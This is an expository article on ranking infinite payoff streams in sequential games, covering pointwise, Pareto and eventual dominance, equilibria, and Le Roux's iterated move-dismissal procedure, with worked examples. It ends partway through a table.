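# Pointwise dominance between infinite payoff streams in sequential games

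## What does a player compare in a game that never ends?

In a sequential game, such as chess, the players move one after another. An infinite sequential game has no last move. Each move brings every player a payoff, a number that measures that player's gain at that stage, so each course of play gives each player an endless sequence of payoffs, called a payoff stream. To choose a move, a player needs a way to decide which of two streams is better. Pointwise dominance is a very cautious method that ranks one stream above another only if its payoff is at least as high at every stage. It leaves many pairs unranked because each stream has a higher payoff than the other at some stage. Economists and game theorists more often reduce a stream to a single number, for instance by discounting later payoffs or by taking a long-run average. The choice of method affects which options a player can rule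 out and which patterns of play are stable.

### A game as a graph

A simple model of endless play is a finite graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows called arcs. Each node is a decision node, where the player who owns it chooses the next move. That player picks one of the arcs leaving the node, every player receives their payoff for that arc, and play moves to the node at its far end. Le Roux (2007), in *Graphs and Path Equilibria*, requires every node to have at least one arc leading out, so that play can always continue. This excludes few games, because a game that stops can be modeled by adding a final node whose only arc loops back to itself and gives every player a payoff of 0.

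Here is a game with two nodes. Ann owns node A, Ben owns node B, and play starts at A.

| Arc | Who chooses it | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stay (A to A) | Ann | 1 | 1 |
| cross (A to B) | Ann | 2 | 1 |
| return (B to A) | Ben | 3 | 2 |
| hold (B to B) | Ben | 0 | 0 |

If Ann always stays, the path is A, A, A, … and both players receive 1, 1, 1, …. If Ann always crosses and Ben always returns, the path is A, B, A, B, …, which gives Ann 2, 3, 2, 3, … and Ben 1, 2, 1, 2, …. If Ann crosses and Ben then holds forever, Ann receives 2, 0, 0, 0, … and Ben receives 1, 0, 0, 0, ….

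All these streams must end in a repeating cycle. The graph has finitely many nodes, so a path must eventually return to a node it has already visited. If the owner of each node always picks the same arc there, everything after that point repeats. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2025), in *Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations*, call such a path a lasso because it has an initial stretch, possibly of length zero, followed by a loop.

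A strategy is a complete plan that fixes a player's move after every history of play leading to one of that player's decision nodes. "Cross on the first visit to A and stay on every later visit" is a strategy for Ann, and if Ben returns, it earns her 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, …. A stationary strategy, which computer scientists call "memoryless", makes the same choice at every visit to a given node, as "always cross" does. Ann and Ben each have two stationary strategies, so there are four combinations to examine. They also have infinitely many other strategies, some of which produce streams that never settle into a cycle. For example, Ann could stay once before crossing, then twice, then three times, and so on. If Ben returns each time, her stream is 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, ….

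### Why a total will not do

In a finite game with one payoff at the end, each player gets a single number per play, so comparing two plays means comparing two numbers, and no theory of streams is needed. Le Roux (2007), in *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria*, describes a small game tree in which player a moves first. If a goes right, the game ends and each player gets 2. If a goes left, player b chooses between an ending where a gets 1 and b gets 0, and an ending where a gets 3 and b gets 1. The game can be solved by backward induction, which starts from the last choice. Player b prefers 1 to 0, so player a will get 3 by going left, which is more than the 2 from going right. Payoffs during the game would not complicate this much, since a finite list of numbers has a finite total.

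An endless game has no last move to work back from, and comparing total payoffs usually fails too. Ann's stream 1, 1, 1, … adds up to infinity. So does 2, 3, 2, 3, …, even though it gives her more at every stage, so comparing totals cannot distinguish the two. With negative payoffs, there may be no total at all. For example, the running total of 1, −1, 1, −1, … alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The economist Rasmusen concludes that players in games without discounting must maximise something other than the sum. Two candidates are average payoffs and the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals.

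The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) gives a starker case, attributed to David Gale. A society has one cake, which neither spoils nor grows, and must share it among endless generations. Consumption must fall towards zero, so well-being approaches the value the scale gives to eating nothing. Every division of the cake therefore has a total of plus infinity if that value is above zero, and minus infinity if it is below. Since the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, the total cannot be used to choose between divisions. There is also no ideal division, because moving cake from a generation with more to one with less always helps, and the only perfectly equal division gives everyone nothing.

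Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, avoided the problem for one class of streams. He asked how much of its income a nation should save, assuming the nation lasts forever. He thought discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and did not do it in his main argument. Instead, he took the highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he named Bliss, and added up the amounts by which actual enjoyment falls short of it. If the nation reaches Bliss, or approaches it quickly enough, the total shortfall is finite, and the nation can try to minimize it.

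Comparing total shortfalls from a common ceiling depends on the streams approaching that ceiling, and streams that cycle forever may not. Measured against a ceiling of 3, Ann's stream 2, 3, 2, 3, … falls short by 1 at every other stage, while 1, 1, 1, … falls short by 2 at every stage. Both total shortfalls are infinite, so again the totals cannot rank the two streams.

### Rankings with gaps

Another approach gives up the single number and ranks the streams directly. Write x ≺ y for "the player prefers y to x". The relation ≺ is a strict partial order if it meets two conditions:

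- it is irreflexive: x ≺ x never holds;
- it is transitive: if x ≺ y and y ≺ z, then x ≺ z.

A player's preference between streams is transitive and never ranks a stream above itself. The player therefore can't prefer each of two streams to the other, because by transitivity each would then rank above itself. These conditions don't require the player to rank every pair. Two different streams are incomparable when neither ranks above the other.

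Suppose Ann prefers one stream to another exactly when it pays her more at every stage. She prefers 2, 3, 2, 3, … to 1, 1, 1, …, but she cannot rank 1, 1, 1, … against 2, 0, 0, 0, …, because the second pays more at stage 1 and less at every later stage. Plays can also be incomparable when there are no numerical payoffs. In *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) consider a player with two targets in the graph, who counts one play as at least as good as another if it reaches every target that the other reaches. A play that reaches only the first target and a play that reaches only the second are then incomparable.

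Two incomparable streams are not necessarily equally good. If p equals q and q equals r, then p equals r, but incomparability need not carry over in this way. The stream 5, 0, 0, 0, … is incomparable with both 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 3, 2, 3, …, yet Ann strictly prefers 2, 3, 2, 3, … to 1, 1, 1, …. Le Roux's graph paper uses the term "strict weak order" for orders in which incomparability does carry over, and Ann's is not one of them.

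Once a ranking has gaps, "nothing beats it" and "it beats everything else" come apart. An option is undominated if the player prefers no available option to it. It is best if the player prefers it to every other available option. Offer Ann a choice among these three streams:

- 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- 2, 3, 2, 3, …
- 5, 0, 0, 0, …

Ann can rule out the constant stream of 1s, because 2, 3, 2, 3, … is higher in every period. Neither of the remaining two streams dominates the other, so her ranking doesn't settle which of them to choose.

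A menu has at most one best option, which is always undominated, and often it has none. Every finite menu, however, has an undominated option. Suppose a player starts from any option and keeps moving to a preferred one whenever there is one. Because the preference is a strict partial order, the player never returns to an earlier option. On a finite menu the moves must therefore end, and they can end only at an undominated option. An infinite menu may have none. For example, among the constant streams 1, 1, 1, …; 2, 2, 2, …; 3, 3, 3, …; and so on, each stream is worse than the next.

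### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own strategy. The exact wording of this definition matters when some outcomes are unranked. In *Non-Determinism and Nash Equilibria for Sequential Game over Partial Order*, Le Roux (2006) illustrates this with a game in which one player makes one move, choosing between two incomparable outcomes. The game has no equilibrium if an equilibrium choice must be at least as good as the alternative, but both choices are equilibria if the alternative only has to be not better. Le Roux takes the second reading, on which a player at equilibrium "cannot get something explicitly better". The two readings agree when the order ranks every pair of outcomes, so the distinction does not arise in traditional game theory.

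In the game of Ann and Ben, "Ann always stays, Ben always holds" is a Nash equilibrium if each player prefers one stream to another only when it gives a higher payoff at every stage. Ben cannot change the outcome by switching, because play never reaches his node. If Ann crosses at some point, she gets 2 once and 0 from then on, which is not an improvement at every stage. If she compared only the payoffs at stage 1, she would cross to get the 2, and the pair would no longer be an equilibrium. So whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium depends on the ordering as well as the graph. A preference that ranks fewer pairs of streams gives players fewer reasons to deviate, and Le Roux proves for finite trees that removing rankings from a preference never destroys an equilibrium.

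This equilibrium includes a plan that Ben would regret if he ever had to carry it out. Starting from B, holding gives him 0, 0, 0, …, while returning to a node where Ann stays gives him 2, 1, 1, 1, …, which is more at every stage. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such plans because its strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every node, including nodes that play does not reach. Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games*, describe it informally as one that would remain an equilibrium if the game started in any position.

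"Ann always crosses, Ben always returns" passes the test because neither player can improve on stage 1, so neither can find a stream that is larger at every stage. Starting from A, Ann gets 2 at stage 1 and no arc gives her more, while Ben gets 1 at stage 1 whatever he plans. Starting from B, Ben gets 2 at stage 1 and no arc gives him more, while Ann gets 3 at stage 1 whatever she plans.

Stationary strategies are enough in this example, but they are not always enough to reach the outcomes players like most. In a small game that Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin describe, player 1 wants to reach one target node as fast as possible, and player 2 wants play to visit another target node infinitely often. In one equilibrium in stationary strategies, play circles between two other nodes and both players miss their targets. Both prefer another equilibrium, in which player 1 leaves the starting node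 in one direction until play has visited player 1's target, and in a different direction afterwards. To do this, player 1 must remember where play has been.

### Where the question arose

The problem of ranking endless streams first arose in the economics of growth. Ramsey's paper had no initial impact because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Depression had made unemployment, a short-run problem, more urgent. By the early 1960s, economists saw the paper as the natural starting point for long-run welfare economics.

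Game theorists met the problem in repeated games, or supergames. Sorin (1992), in the *Handbook of Game Theory*, distinguishes these from one-shot situations because they allow threats and cooperative plans. Robert Aumann separated finitely from infinitely repeated games in 1959. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, Aumann and Lloyd Shapley used the limit of means, the long-run average payoff per stage, in an unpublished paper of 1976. Ariel Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in supergames with the overtaking criterion* (1979) used running totals instead. Sorin (2023) traces both lines of work to Reinhard Selten's 1975 demand that punishments be credible. A punishment is credible only if carrying it out is itself an equilibrium of the game that remains, and Ben's plan to hold does not meet this condition.

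Computer scientists and logicians came to this question later, through games whose outcomes need not be numbers. Herbert Simon in 1955 and David Blackwell in 1956 had already studied games that pay in vectors, where one outcome can be better on one count and worse on another. Le Roux's papers of 2005 to 2007 replaced payoffs with abstract outcomes and gave each player an arbitrary preference relation over them. *Infinite Sequential Nash Equilibrium* (Le Roux, 2013) extended this to infinite play by assigning one abstract outcome to each infinite sequence of choices. In recent work by Bruyère and her co-authors, a finite automaton reads two plays side by side and determines whether the player prefers the second.

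*Discrete Nondeterminism and Nash Equilibria for Strategy-Based Games* (Le Roux, 2007) compares endless payoff sequences stage by stage. A player rejects any option that leads to a sequence worse at every stage than the one another option would give. Le Roux offers this comparison as "only an example" and mentions lexicographic ordering, which ranks two sequences by the first stage at which they differ, as another natural choice.

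## When is one payoff stream better at every stage?

Write x₁, x₂, x₃, … for a payoff stream x, so that xₖ is the payoff at stage k. There are two common ways to say exactly when one stream is better than another stage by stage, and they differ over ties:

- Stream y strictly dominates stream x if yₖ > xₖ at every stage k.
- Stream y Pareto-dominates stream x if yₖ ≥ xₖ at every stage k, and yₖ > xₖ at one stage or more.

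Stream y strictly dominates stream x if its payoff is higher at every stage. It Pareto-dominates x if its payoff is higher at one or more stages and lower at none. Economists usually apply this second idea, named after Vilfredo Pareto, to people rather than stages, and call a change a Pareto improvement if it helps somebody and hurts nobody. Strict dominance implies Pareto dominance, so the Pareto version ranks every pair that the strict version ranks, in the same direction, and also ranks some pairs whose payoffs are equal at some stages.

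Le Roux's *Discrete Nondeterminism and Nash Equilibria for Strategy-Based Games* (2007) uses the strict comparison, in a form that also covers stages with several possible payoffs. Le Roux's graph paper uses the Pareto comparison. Under the Pareto comparison, 0, 1, 0, 1, … ranks below 1, 1, 1, 1, …, which ranks below 1, 3, 1, 3, …. However, 0, 1, 1, 1, … does not rank below 1, 0, 0, 0, ….

Economists who study streams of well-being across generations use different names for these ideas, and the names can mislead. Alcantud (2012), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, lists them as conditions that a ranking of streams might have to meet. "Weak Pareto" requires the ranking to put y above x whenever y strictly dominates x, and "strong Pareto" requires this whenever y Pareto-dominates x. The condition for strict dominance is called "weak" because it applies to fewer pairs, so more rankings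 meet it. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, adds an intermediate condition, which applies when y's payoff is never lower than x's and is higher at infinitely many stages.

### Four streams

Four streams will serve as test cases from here on. Their letters have nothing to do with the nodes in Ann and Ben's game.

- A = 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- B = 3, 0, 3, 0, …
- C = 0, 2, 2, 2, …
- D = 0, 0, 0, 0, …

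Stream A strictly dominates D. Streams B and C only Pareto-dominate D, because B ties with D at every even stage and C ties with D at stage 1. None of A, B and C dominates another under either version of dominance, because their order from highest to lowest payoff is B, A, C at stage 1 and the reverse at stage 2.

Both versions use only the order of the payoffs within each stage, so a gain at one stage never makes up for a loss at another, however much larger the gain is. The stream 0, 100, 100, 100, … is incomparable with A because it pays one unit less at stage 1. Dominance also doesn't require a minimum margin. Lauwers compares 1, 1/2, 1/3, … with D. The first stream strictly dominates D because it pays more at every stage, even though its lead shrinks towards zero.

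The main argument for comparing streams stage by stage is that a player doesn't have to decide how much a payoff at stage 50 matters compared with one at stage 1. The result stays the same if both streams' payoffs at each stage are multiplied by a positive number, even if that number differs between stages. However, the rule doesn't rank A against 0, 100, 100, 100, …, although most people would find that choice easy.

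### Why dominance is a strict partial order

No stream pays more than itself at any stage, so no stream dominates itself in either sense. Strict dominance is also transitive. If y strictly dominates x and z strictly dominates y, then zₖ > yₖ > xₖ at every stage k, so z strictly dominates x.

If y Pareto-dominates x and z Pareto-dominates y, then z Pareto-dominates x. At every stage k, zₖ ≥ yₖ ≥ xₖ. Because y Pareto-dominates x, there is also some stage m at which yₘ > xₘ, and at that stage zₘ ≥ yₘ > xₘ.

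As Le Roux points out, the argument for strict dominance works whenever the player's preference over single payoffs is a strict partial order, even if the payoffs are not numbers. For Pareto dominance, the condition "never pays less" becomes ambiguous when some payoffs can't be ranked against each other. It could mean "equal or better at every stage" or merely "not worse at any stage".

The second reading can break transitivity. Suppose the payoffs are baskets of fruit, and a player prefers one basket to another only if it has at least as many apples and as many pears, and more of one of them. Three streams start and continue as follows:

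| Stream | Stage 1 | Every later stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 2 apples, 2 pears | nothing |
| y | 0 apples, 5 pears | 1 apple, 1 pear |
| z | 1 apple, 1 pear | 2 apples, 2 pears |

The first basket of y is not worse than that of x, since it has more pears, and y is better later. So y dominates x under the "not worse" reading. Likewise, z dominates y. But z does not dominate x, because z's first basket is worse than x's.

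Le Roux avoids the problem in both papers. The graph paper uses "not worse" but assumes that incomparability between single payoffs is transitive, which is false for the baskets. The other paper's Pareto comparison for functions uses "equal or better", which works for any strict partial order. The two readings are equivalent when payoffs are numerical.

As Ann's ranking showed, incomparability between streams is not transitive, even when the payoffs are numbers. A player could swap 2, 2, 2, … for B, then B for A. Neither swap is for a lower-ranked stream, but the player ends up with less at every stage. So it isn't safe to settle such choices by a coin toss, at least if the player will face several of them in a row.

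Strict dominance also leaves B unranked against both A and D, although A strictly dominates D. Pareto dominance closes this gap by ranking B above D.

### Ignoring the first stages

Stream C is behind A at stage 1 and ahead at every later stage. A player who cares only about the long run may want to rank C higher. Eventual dominance gives this ranking. A stream y eventually dominates x if there is a stage N such that yₖ > xₖ for every k ≥ N. C eventually dominates A, with N = 2.

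This is also a strict partial order. If y is ahead of x from stage 10 onwards and z is ahead of y from stage 25 onwards, then z is ahead of x from stage 25 onwards. Changing finitely many payoffs never changes how two streams compare, because we can choose N beyond the last change.

The table shows which stream of each pair ranks higher under the three comparisons.

| Pair | Strict dominance | Pareto dominance | Eventual dominance |
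| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and D | A | A | A |
| B and D | neither | B | neither |
| C and D | neither | C | C |
| A and C | neither | neither | C |
| A and B | neither | neither | neither |
| B and C | neither | neither | neither |

Strict dominance is the special case of eventual dominance with N = 1. Pareto dominance is not a special case, because B Pareto-dominates D but ties with it at every even stage. A looser version would rank B above D by requiring only that y's payoff is never lower from stage N onwards and is higher at infinitely many stages. If one higher payoff were enough, 1, 0, 0, 0, … would rank above D, and changing only the payoff at stage 1 would undo that ranking.

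Eventual dominance is much less cautious than the other two. A stream that pays 0 for a million stages and 1 afterwards eventually dominates one that pays 100 for a million stages and 0 afterwards. A permanent gain, however small, outweighs any loss that lasts finitely many stages, however large. A player who thinks the game might stop one day has good reason to reject this ranking. Eventual dominance still doesn't rank B against A or C, since B keeps moving ahead and falling behind. Ranking those pairs requires adding up or averaging payoffs across stages, as discounting and the long-run criteria do.

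### Adding a common start

Two courses of play in a game often share their first few moves and then split. A player can compare them from the node where they split or from the start of the game. Comparing from the start puts the same payoffs at the beginning of both streams, which can affect the result.

Put a payoff of 5 in front of A and D:

- 5, 1, 1, 1, …
- 5, 0, 0, 0, …

Adding the same opening payoffs to streams x and y, or removing a shared opening, does not change whether y Pareto-dominates x, because the shared stages are ties and the other stages compare as before. Strict dominance is lost if even one shared stage is added, since it requires a higher payoff at every stage, and the streams are then unranked by that criterion. Eventual dominance still holds, but the stage N from which it holds increases by the length of the added opening.

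Le Roux calls a relation "A-prefix" if adding a common start to two streams preserves their ranking, and "E-prefix" if eliminating a common start preserves it. *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* (2016) calls a preference "prefix-linear" if both conditions hold, while Bruyère and Raskin use that term for the A-prefix condition alone. Pareto and eventual dominance meet both conditions. Strict dominance never ranks two streams with a common start, so it is vacuously E-prefix but not A-prefix.

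Bruyère and Raskin also define a much stronger condition, prefix-independence, under which adding different starts to the two streams, even starts of different lengths, never changes how they compare. None of the three kinds of dominance meets it. Eventual dominance comes closest, since it allows different starts of equal length. But starts of different lengths can change the result. The stream 4, 1, 4, 1, … strictly dominates B, which is 3, 0, 3, 0, …. If we add a 0 to the front of the first stream but not to B, the first stream becomes 0, 4, 1, 4, 1, …, and each stream is ahead at every other stage.

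A common start can also change comparisons other than strict dominance. Suppose a player ranks streams by their lowest payoff, a rule Alcantud calls the Rawlsian criterion, after the philosopher John Rawls. Stream A then ranks above D, but adding a payoff of 0 to the start of both makes them tie. Under strict dominance, a common start turns a preference into incomparability rather than a tie.

In the game of Ann and Ben, for example, suppose Ann always crosses. From Ben's node, always returning gives him 2, 1, 2, 1, … and holding gives him 0, 0, 0, …, so returning strictly dominates holding. From Ann's node, where the game begins, returning gives him 1, 2, 1, 2, … and holding gives him 1, 0, 0, 0, …. These streams tie at stage 1, so neither strictly dominates the other.

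As a result, "Ann always crosses, Ben always holds" is a Nash equilibrium from Ann's node if both players use strict dominance, because neither can raise their own stage 1 payoff. Ann receives 2, 0, 0, 0, …, but would receive 2, 3, 2, 3, … if Ben returned. Under Pareto dominance, Ben prefers to return, so this is no longer an equilibrium.

The same thing happens in every game where one player moves at a time. Only the owner of the starting node can affect the payoffs at stage 1, so under strict dominance no other player can have a reason to deviate in play from that node, whatever losses they face later. Nash equilibrium with strict dominance is therefore a very weak requirement in such games. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stronger requirement because it must hold from every node, and each owner moves at stage 1 when play starts at their node.

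A player who uses strict dominance may be unable to rank two streams with the same early payoffs at the start of the game, but able to rank them later, when only the remainders are left to compare. The player never ranks them the opposite way at the earlier node. If y strictly dominates x from the later node, then y still Pareto-dominates x when the shared early payoffs are included, so x cannot dominate y.

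### How often dominance ranks two streams

Every extra stage is another chance for the comparison to fail. If each payoff in two n-stage streams is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the first stream is higher at any given stage with probability 1/2, and at all n stages with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The second stream has the same chance of being higher throughout, so dominance ranks the pair with probability 2 × 2⁻ⁿ = 2¹⁻ⁿ, the figure that Lauwers gives.

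| Stages | Chance that dominance ranks the pair |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 |

For infinite streams of this kind, the probability that one dominates the other is zero. Strict and Pareto dominance are equally likely here because exact ties have probability zero.

Strict and Pareto dominance differ greatly in practice when payoffs take only a few values, because ties are then common. Suppose each payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Strict dominance requires one stream to be all 1s and the other all 0s, which for ten stages happens once in 524,288 pairs. Pareto dominance ranks a pair of n-stage streams with probability 2 × ((3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ), which is about 11 percent for ten stages but still falls to roughly one in a million for 50.

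Most of the difficulty in comparing streams comes from keeping track of which payoff arrives when. If a player does not care about the order of the stages, each stream can be sorted from highest payoff to lowest before the comparison. Lauwers gives the chance that one sorted stream then beats the other as 2/(n + 1), or 2 in 11 for ten stages. One can check this by mixing the 2n payoffs together and reading them from highest to lowest. A stream wins if it never falls behind in the count of payoffs read so far, which happens for each stream in 1 in n + 1 of the possible orderings. If every payoff is 0 or 1, sorting ranks every pair that does not tie, since the stream with more 1s wins. But ignoring timing is a substantial assumption about a stream of payoffs.

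Researchers in optimization have the same problem when they compare designs on many objectives, which correspond to stages here. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) describes how dominance separates solutions less well as objectives are added, so that a given solution becomes more likely to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no other solution Pareto-dominates it. Adding rivals makes a given solution less likely to be Pareto optimal, but only slowly. On a menu of 100 random ten-stage streams, each of the 99 rivals dominates a given stream with probability 1 in 1,024. The expected number of rivals that dominate it is therefore just under 0.1, and on average at least 90 of the 100 streams are undominated.

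These odds are a poor guide to any particular game, because payoffs in a game are not independent draws. If one option gives the same payoffs as another plus a bonus at every stage, dominance always ranks the two. When all players use stationary strategies on a finite graph, each stream is a finite opening followed by a repeating cycle, so we only need to compare finitely many stages. The number of stages is the length of the longer opening plus the least common multiple of the cycle lengths, after which the same pairs of payoffs recur. For B and C, this is three stages.

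Two streams with no opening repeat 2 and 3 payoffs respectively, and all five payoffs are drawn independently from the numbers between 0 and 1. Over the six stages that need checking, every payoff in one cycle is compared with every payoff in the other, so one stream dominates exactly when its lowest payoff exceeds the other's highest. The probability of this is 1 in 5. It would be 1 in 32 if both streams' payoffs were drawn independently at each of the six stages. The probability falls as the cycles get longer, and is 1 in 231 for cycles of 5 and 6 payoffs.

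## Which options can a player dismiss at a decision node?

An option at a decision node rarely leads to a single payoff stream, because the stream also depends on what the other players do later. To rule out an option, a player must therefore assume something about the others' moves. Le Roux's 2007 procedure starts with the weakest possible assumption, that the others might do anything the graph allows. A player dismisses an option only if, at every stage, its best possible payoff is worse than the worst possible payoff from some alternative. Once the players have dismissed some options, fewer courses of play remain, so they compare again and may be able to dismiss more.

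### The procedure

Each player begins with every move permitted at every node. A plan here is a stationary strategy, which fixes one move at each node the player owns.

If one player adopts a plan and the others may use any of their permitted moves, the plan gives a sequence of sets of possible payoffs, one for each stage, rather than a single payoff stream. The set for a given stage contains the player's payoffs on every arc that play could take next from the nodes it could have reached by then.

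Set Y beats set X if every member of Y is higher than every member of X. For example, {2, 3} beats {0, 1}, but neither {0, 2} nor {1} beats the other. One sequence of sets beats another if its set beats the other's at every stage. When every set has a single member, this is strict dominance.

Each round goes as follows:

1. At each node, the owner works out the sequence of sets that each plan would give if play started there.
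2. The owner keeps a move if at least one plan that uses it gives a sequence that no other plan's sequence beats. Otherwise the owner drops the move.
3. If anyone dropped a move, the players begin another round with the moves that are left.

Step 2 considers plans because a player may own several nodes and could follow a sensible move now with a foolish one later. The player drops a move only if no choice of later moves would justify keeping it. The rival plans always include plans that use moves the player has already dropped.

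Le Roux also allows several players to choose simultaneously at the same node, and their combined choices determine the payoffs and the next node. A node with one owner is the special case in which only one player has a real choice.

### Ann and Bob

Ann now plays a different game, against Bob. Each owns one node, and play starts at Ann's.

| Arc | Who chooses it | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
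| stay (loops at Ann's node) | Ann | 1 | 1 |
| go (leads to Bob's node) | Ann | 2 | 0 |
| left (loops at Bob's node) | Bob | 2 | 2 |
| right (loops at Bob's node) | Bob | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, with every move permitted, the plans give these sequences from their owners' nodes:

| Plan | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Every later stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann stays | {1} | {1} | {1} |
| Ann goes | {2} | {0, 2} | {0, 2} |
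| Bob plays left | {2} | {2} | {2} |
| Bob plays right | {1} | {1} | {1} |

Ann cannot dismiss any option yet. Going gives her a higher payoff at stage 1, but afterwards she might get 0 or 2, and neither {0, 2} nor {1} dominates the other. Bob's comparison doesn't depend on Ann, since play never leaves his node. He gets 2 forever from left and 1 forever from right, so he dismisses right.

In the second round, going gives Ann {2} at every stage and staying gives her {1}, so she drops stay. A third round changes nothing. Ann goes and Bob plays left forever, which gives Ann 2, 2, 2, … and Bob 0, 2, 2, 2, ….

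This resembles backward induction, but it does not require a last move to start from. Ann must know Bob's payoffs and trust him to avoid a move that is worse for him at every stage, though Bob needs no such trust. In longer games, each further round can require another layer of trust, with one player relying on what a second player believes about a third.

In the earlier game of Ann and Ben, the procedure excludes "Ann always crosses, Ben always holds", which was a Nash equilibrium under strict dominance. The procedure compares Ben's moves from his node, where returning gives him a higher payoff than holding at every stage, so he dismisses holding. Ann then dismisses staying.

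Le Roux's example contains four dismissals. Two players, vertical and horizontal, choose rows and columns respectively at several linked nodes. Horizontal first drops a move that yields 0 forever, because the alternative always yields something positive. At another node, vertical drops the bottom row because it leads only to 0s and 1s, while the top row leads to payoffs of at least 2. (The printed text says "top", which must be a slip, since the top row is better.) At a third node, horizontal then drops a move that yields 1s and 2s in favor of one that yields 3s and 4s, after which vertical drops a move there too.

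### Why every node keeps a move

The procedure must stop, because a finite graph has finitely many moves and every round except the last removes at least one. It is less obvious that the players always keep at least one move at every node. Le Roux's proof depends on what happens to a comparison when the other players have fewer options.

When other players drop moves, the sets in a player's sequences can lose members but cannot gain any. If every member of Y is higher than every member of X, this remains true as members are removed, as long as neither set becomes empty. So a plan that beats another in one round still beats it in every later round, and a player never has a reason to take back a dropped move.

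The comparison is also a strict partial order. No non-empty set beats itself, and the argument that strict dominance is transitive applies to non-empty sets too.

Each player has finitely many plans, and every finite set of options has an undominated one under a strict partial order. So in every round, at every node, at least one plan gives a payoff sequence that no other plan's sequence dominates. The player cannot have dropped that plan's move at the node in an earlier round, because then some other plan would still dominate the plan now. Every node therefore keeps at least one move.

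The permitted moves at the end form a set-valued equilibrium, in which no player would drop any of their own permitted moves given those of the other players. Every finite game of this kind has one. The procedure finds the largest, which contains the permitted moves of every other equilibrium. If a player would keep a move when the other players have only the moves permitted in a smaller equilibrium, the player will also keep it when they have more. For the same reason, the order of dismissals doesn't affect the result, and a player who overlooks a dismissal in one round can make it in the next.

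The proof works with any strict partial order whose rankings still hold when the sets shrink. A Pareto version and an eventual version both qualify. The Pareto version requires that no member of X's set is higher than any member of Y's at any stage, and that at one or more stages every member of Y's set is higher than every member of X's. The eventual version requires every member of Y's set to be higher than every member of X's at all stages from some point on. Either can dismiss more moves than the strict version, and both still leave at least one move at every node.

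### What the surviving moves mean

A set-valued equilibrium is guaranteed to exist partly because it requires so little. Suppose that Ann and Bob each show heads or tails at every stage. Ann gets 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise, and Bob gets the reverse. No pair of stationary strategies is a Nash equilibrium, because the loser could show the other side of the coin and win at every stage. The set-valued equilibrium exists, but neither player can dismiss any move, because every plan gives the payoff set {0, 1} at every stage.

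The permitted moves also need not be consistent with one another. Bolt, Hedges and Zahn (2018), in *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions*, use the same comparison of sets in finite games with payoffs at the end. Working backwards from the last move, they find exactly the plays that remain after repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies. These can include plays that no subgame-perfect equilibrium produces.

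For example, suppose Ann can end the game and get 1, or let Bob choose between an ending that gives her 0 and one that gives her 2. Bob gets the same payoff from both, so he keeps both. Ann then compares {1} with {0, 2} and also keeps both of her moves. The play in which Ann lets Bob choose and gets 0 therefore survives. This cannot happen in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because Ann would end the game if Bob's strategy gave her 0. As Bolt and colleagues explain, a move survives their procedure if it makes sense under some plausible guess about what later players will do. Subgame perfection also requires the guess to be right.

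### How much work it takes

Comparing two infinite sequences of sets takes finitely many steps. The set of nodes that play could reach at one stage determines the set it could reach at the next. A finite graph has finitely many sets of nodes, so both sequences eventually repeat.

The number of plans is a bigger problem. Le Roux gives a rough time bound for one-shot games, in which all players choose once, at the same time. If the game has P strategy profiles (combinations of one strategy per player), the procedure takes at most P rounds. Each round tests at most P strategies, and each test takes at most 3P comparisons, so the total is at most 3P³ comparisons.

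This bound grows exponentially with the number of nodes. With two moves at each of 20 nodes, the players have 2²⁰ combinations of stationary strategies, or just over a million, and cubing that gives a bound of about 10¹⁸. The number of rounds stays small because at most 20 of the 40 moves can be eliminated, but a player who owns ten of the nodes has 1,024 plans to compare. These counts do not rule out a faster method.

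### When the comparison is too cautious

Suppose Ann and Bob choose at the same time at a single node, which always loops back to itself. Ann receives:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann plays low | 1 | 3 |
| Ann plays high | 2 | 4 |

Whichever choice Bob makes, if he repeats it at every stage, high gives Ann 1 more than low each time. But the procedure compares low's set of payoffs, {1, 3}, with high's, {2, 4}, and 3 is greater than 2, so Ann keeps both moves. The sets don't record that the 3 and the 2 come from different choices by Bob.

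The same caution makes sense if low and high lead to separate nodes where Bob moves next. Bob could then respond to low by giving Ann 3 and to high by giving her 2, since stationary strategies can prescribe different moves at different nodes. Even with a single node, if Bob remembered Ann's first move, he could reward low with 3s and punish high with 2s from stage 2 onwards. The sets are too coarse only when the same choice by Bob determines both payoffs.

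Ties can also prevent a player from dismissing a worse option. Suppose two arcs lead from Ann's node to Bob's, one paying her 1 and the other 2, and Bob's only arc leads back and pays her 0. Her two plans give 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 2, 0, 2, 0, …. She would obviously choose the second, but the streams tie at every even stage, so the strict version cannot dismiss the first, though the Pareto version can. If Bob instead had two arcs back, paying Ann 0 or 5, even the Pareto version would fail, because the first plan could pay her 5 at stage 2 while the second paid her 0.

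For one-shot games, Le Roux also uses a finer comparison, which looks at each combination of the opponents' moves separately. In one of the examples, a game with five rows and five columns shrinks over four rounds to two rows and two columns. Just before the last round, the column player's payoffs are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
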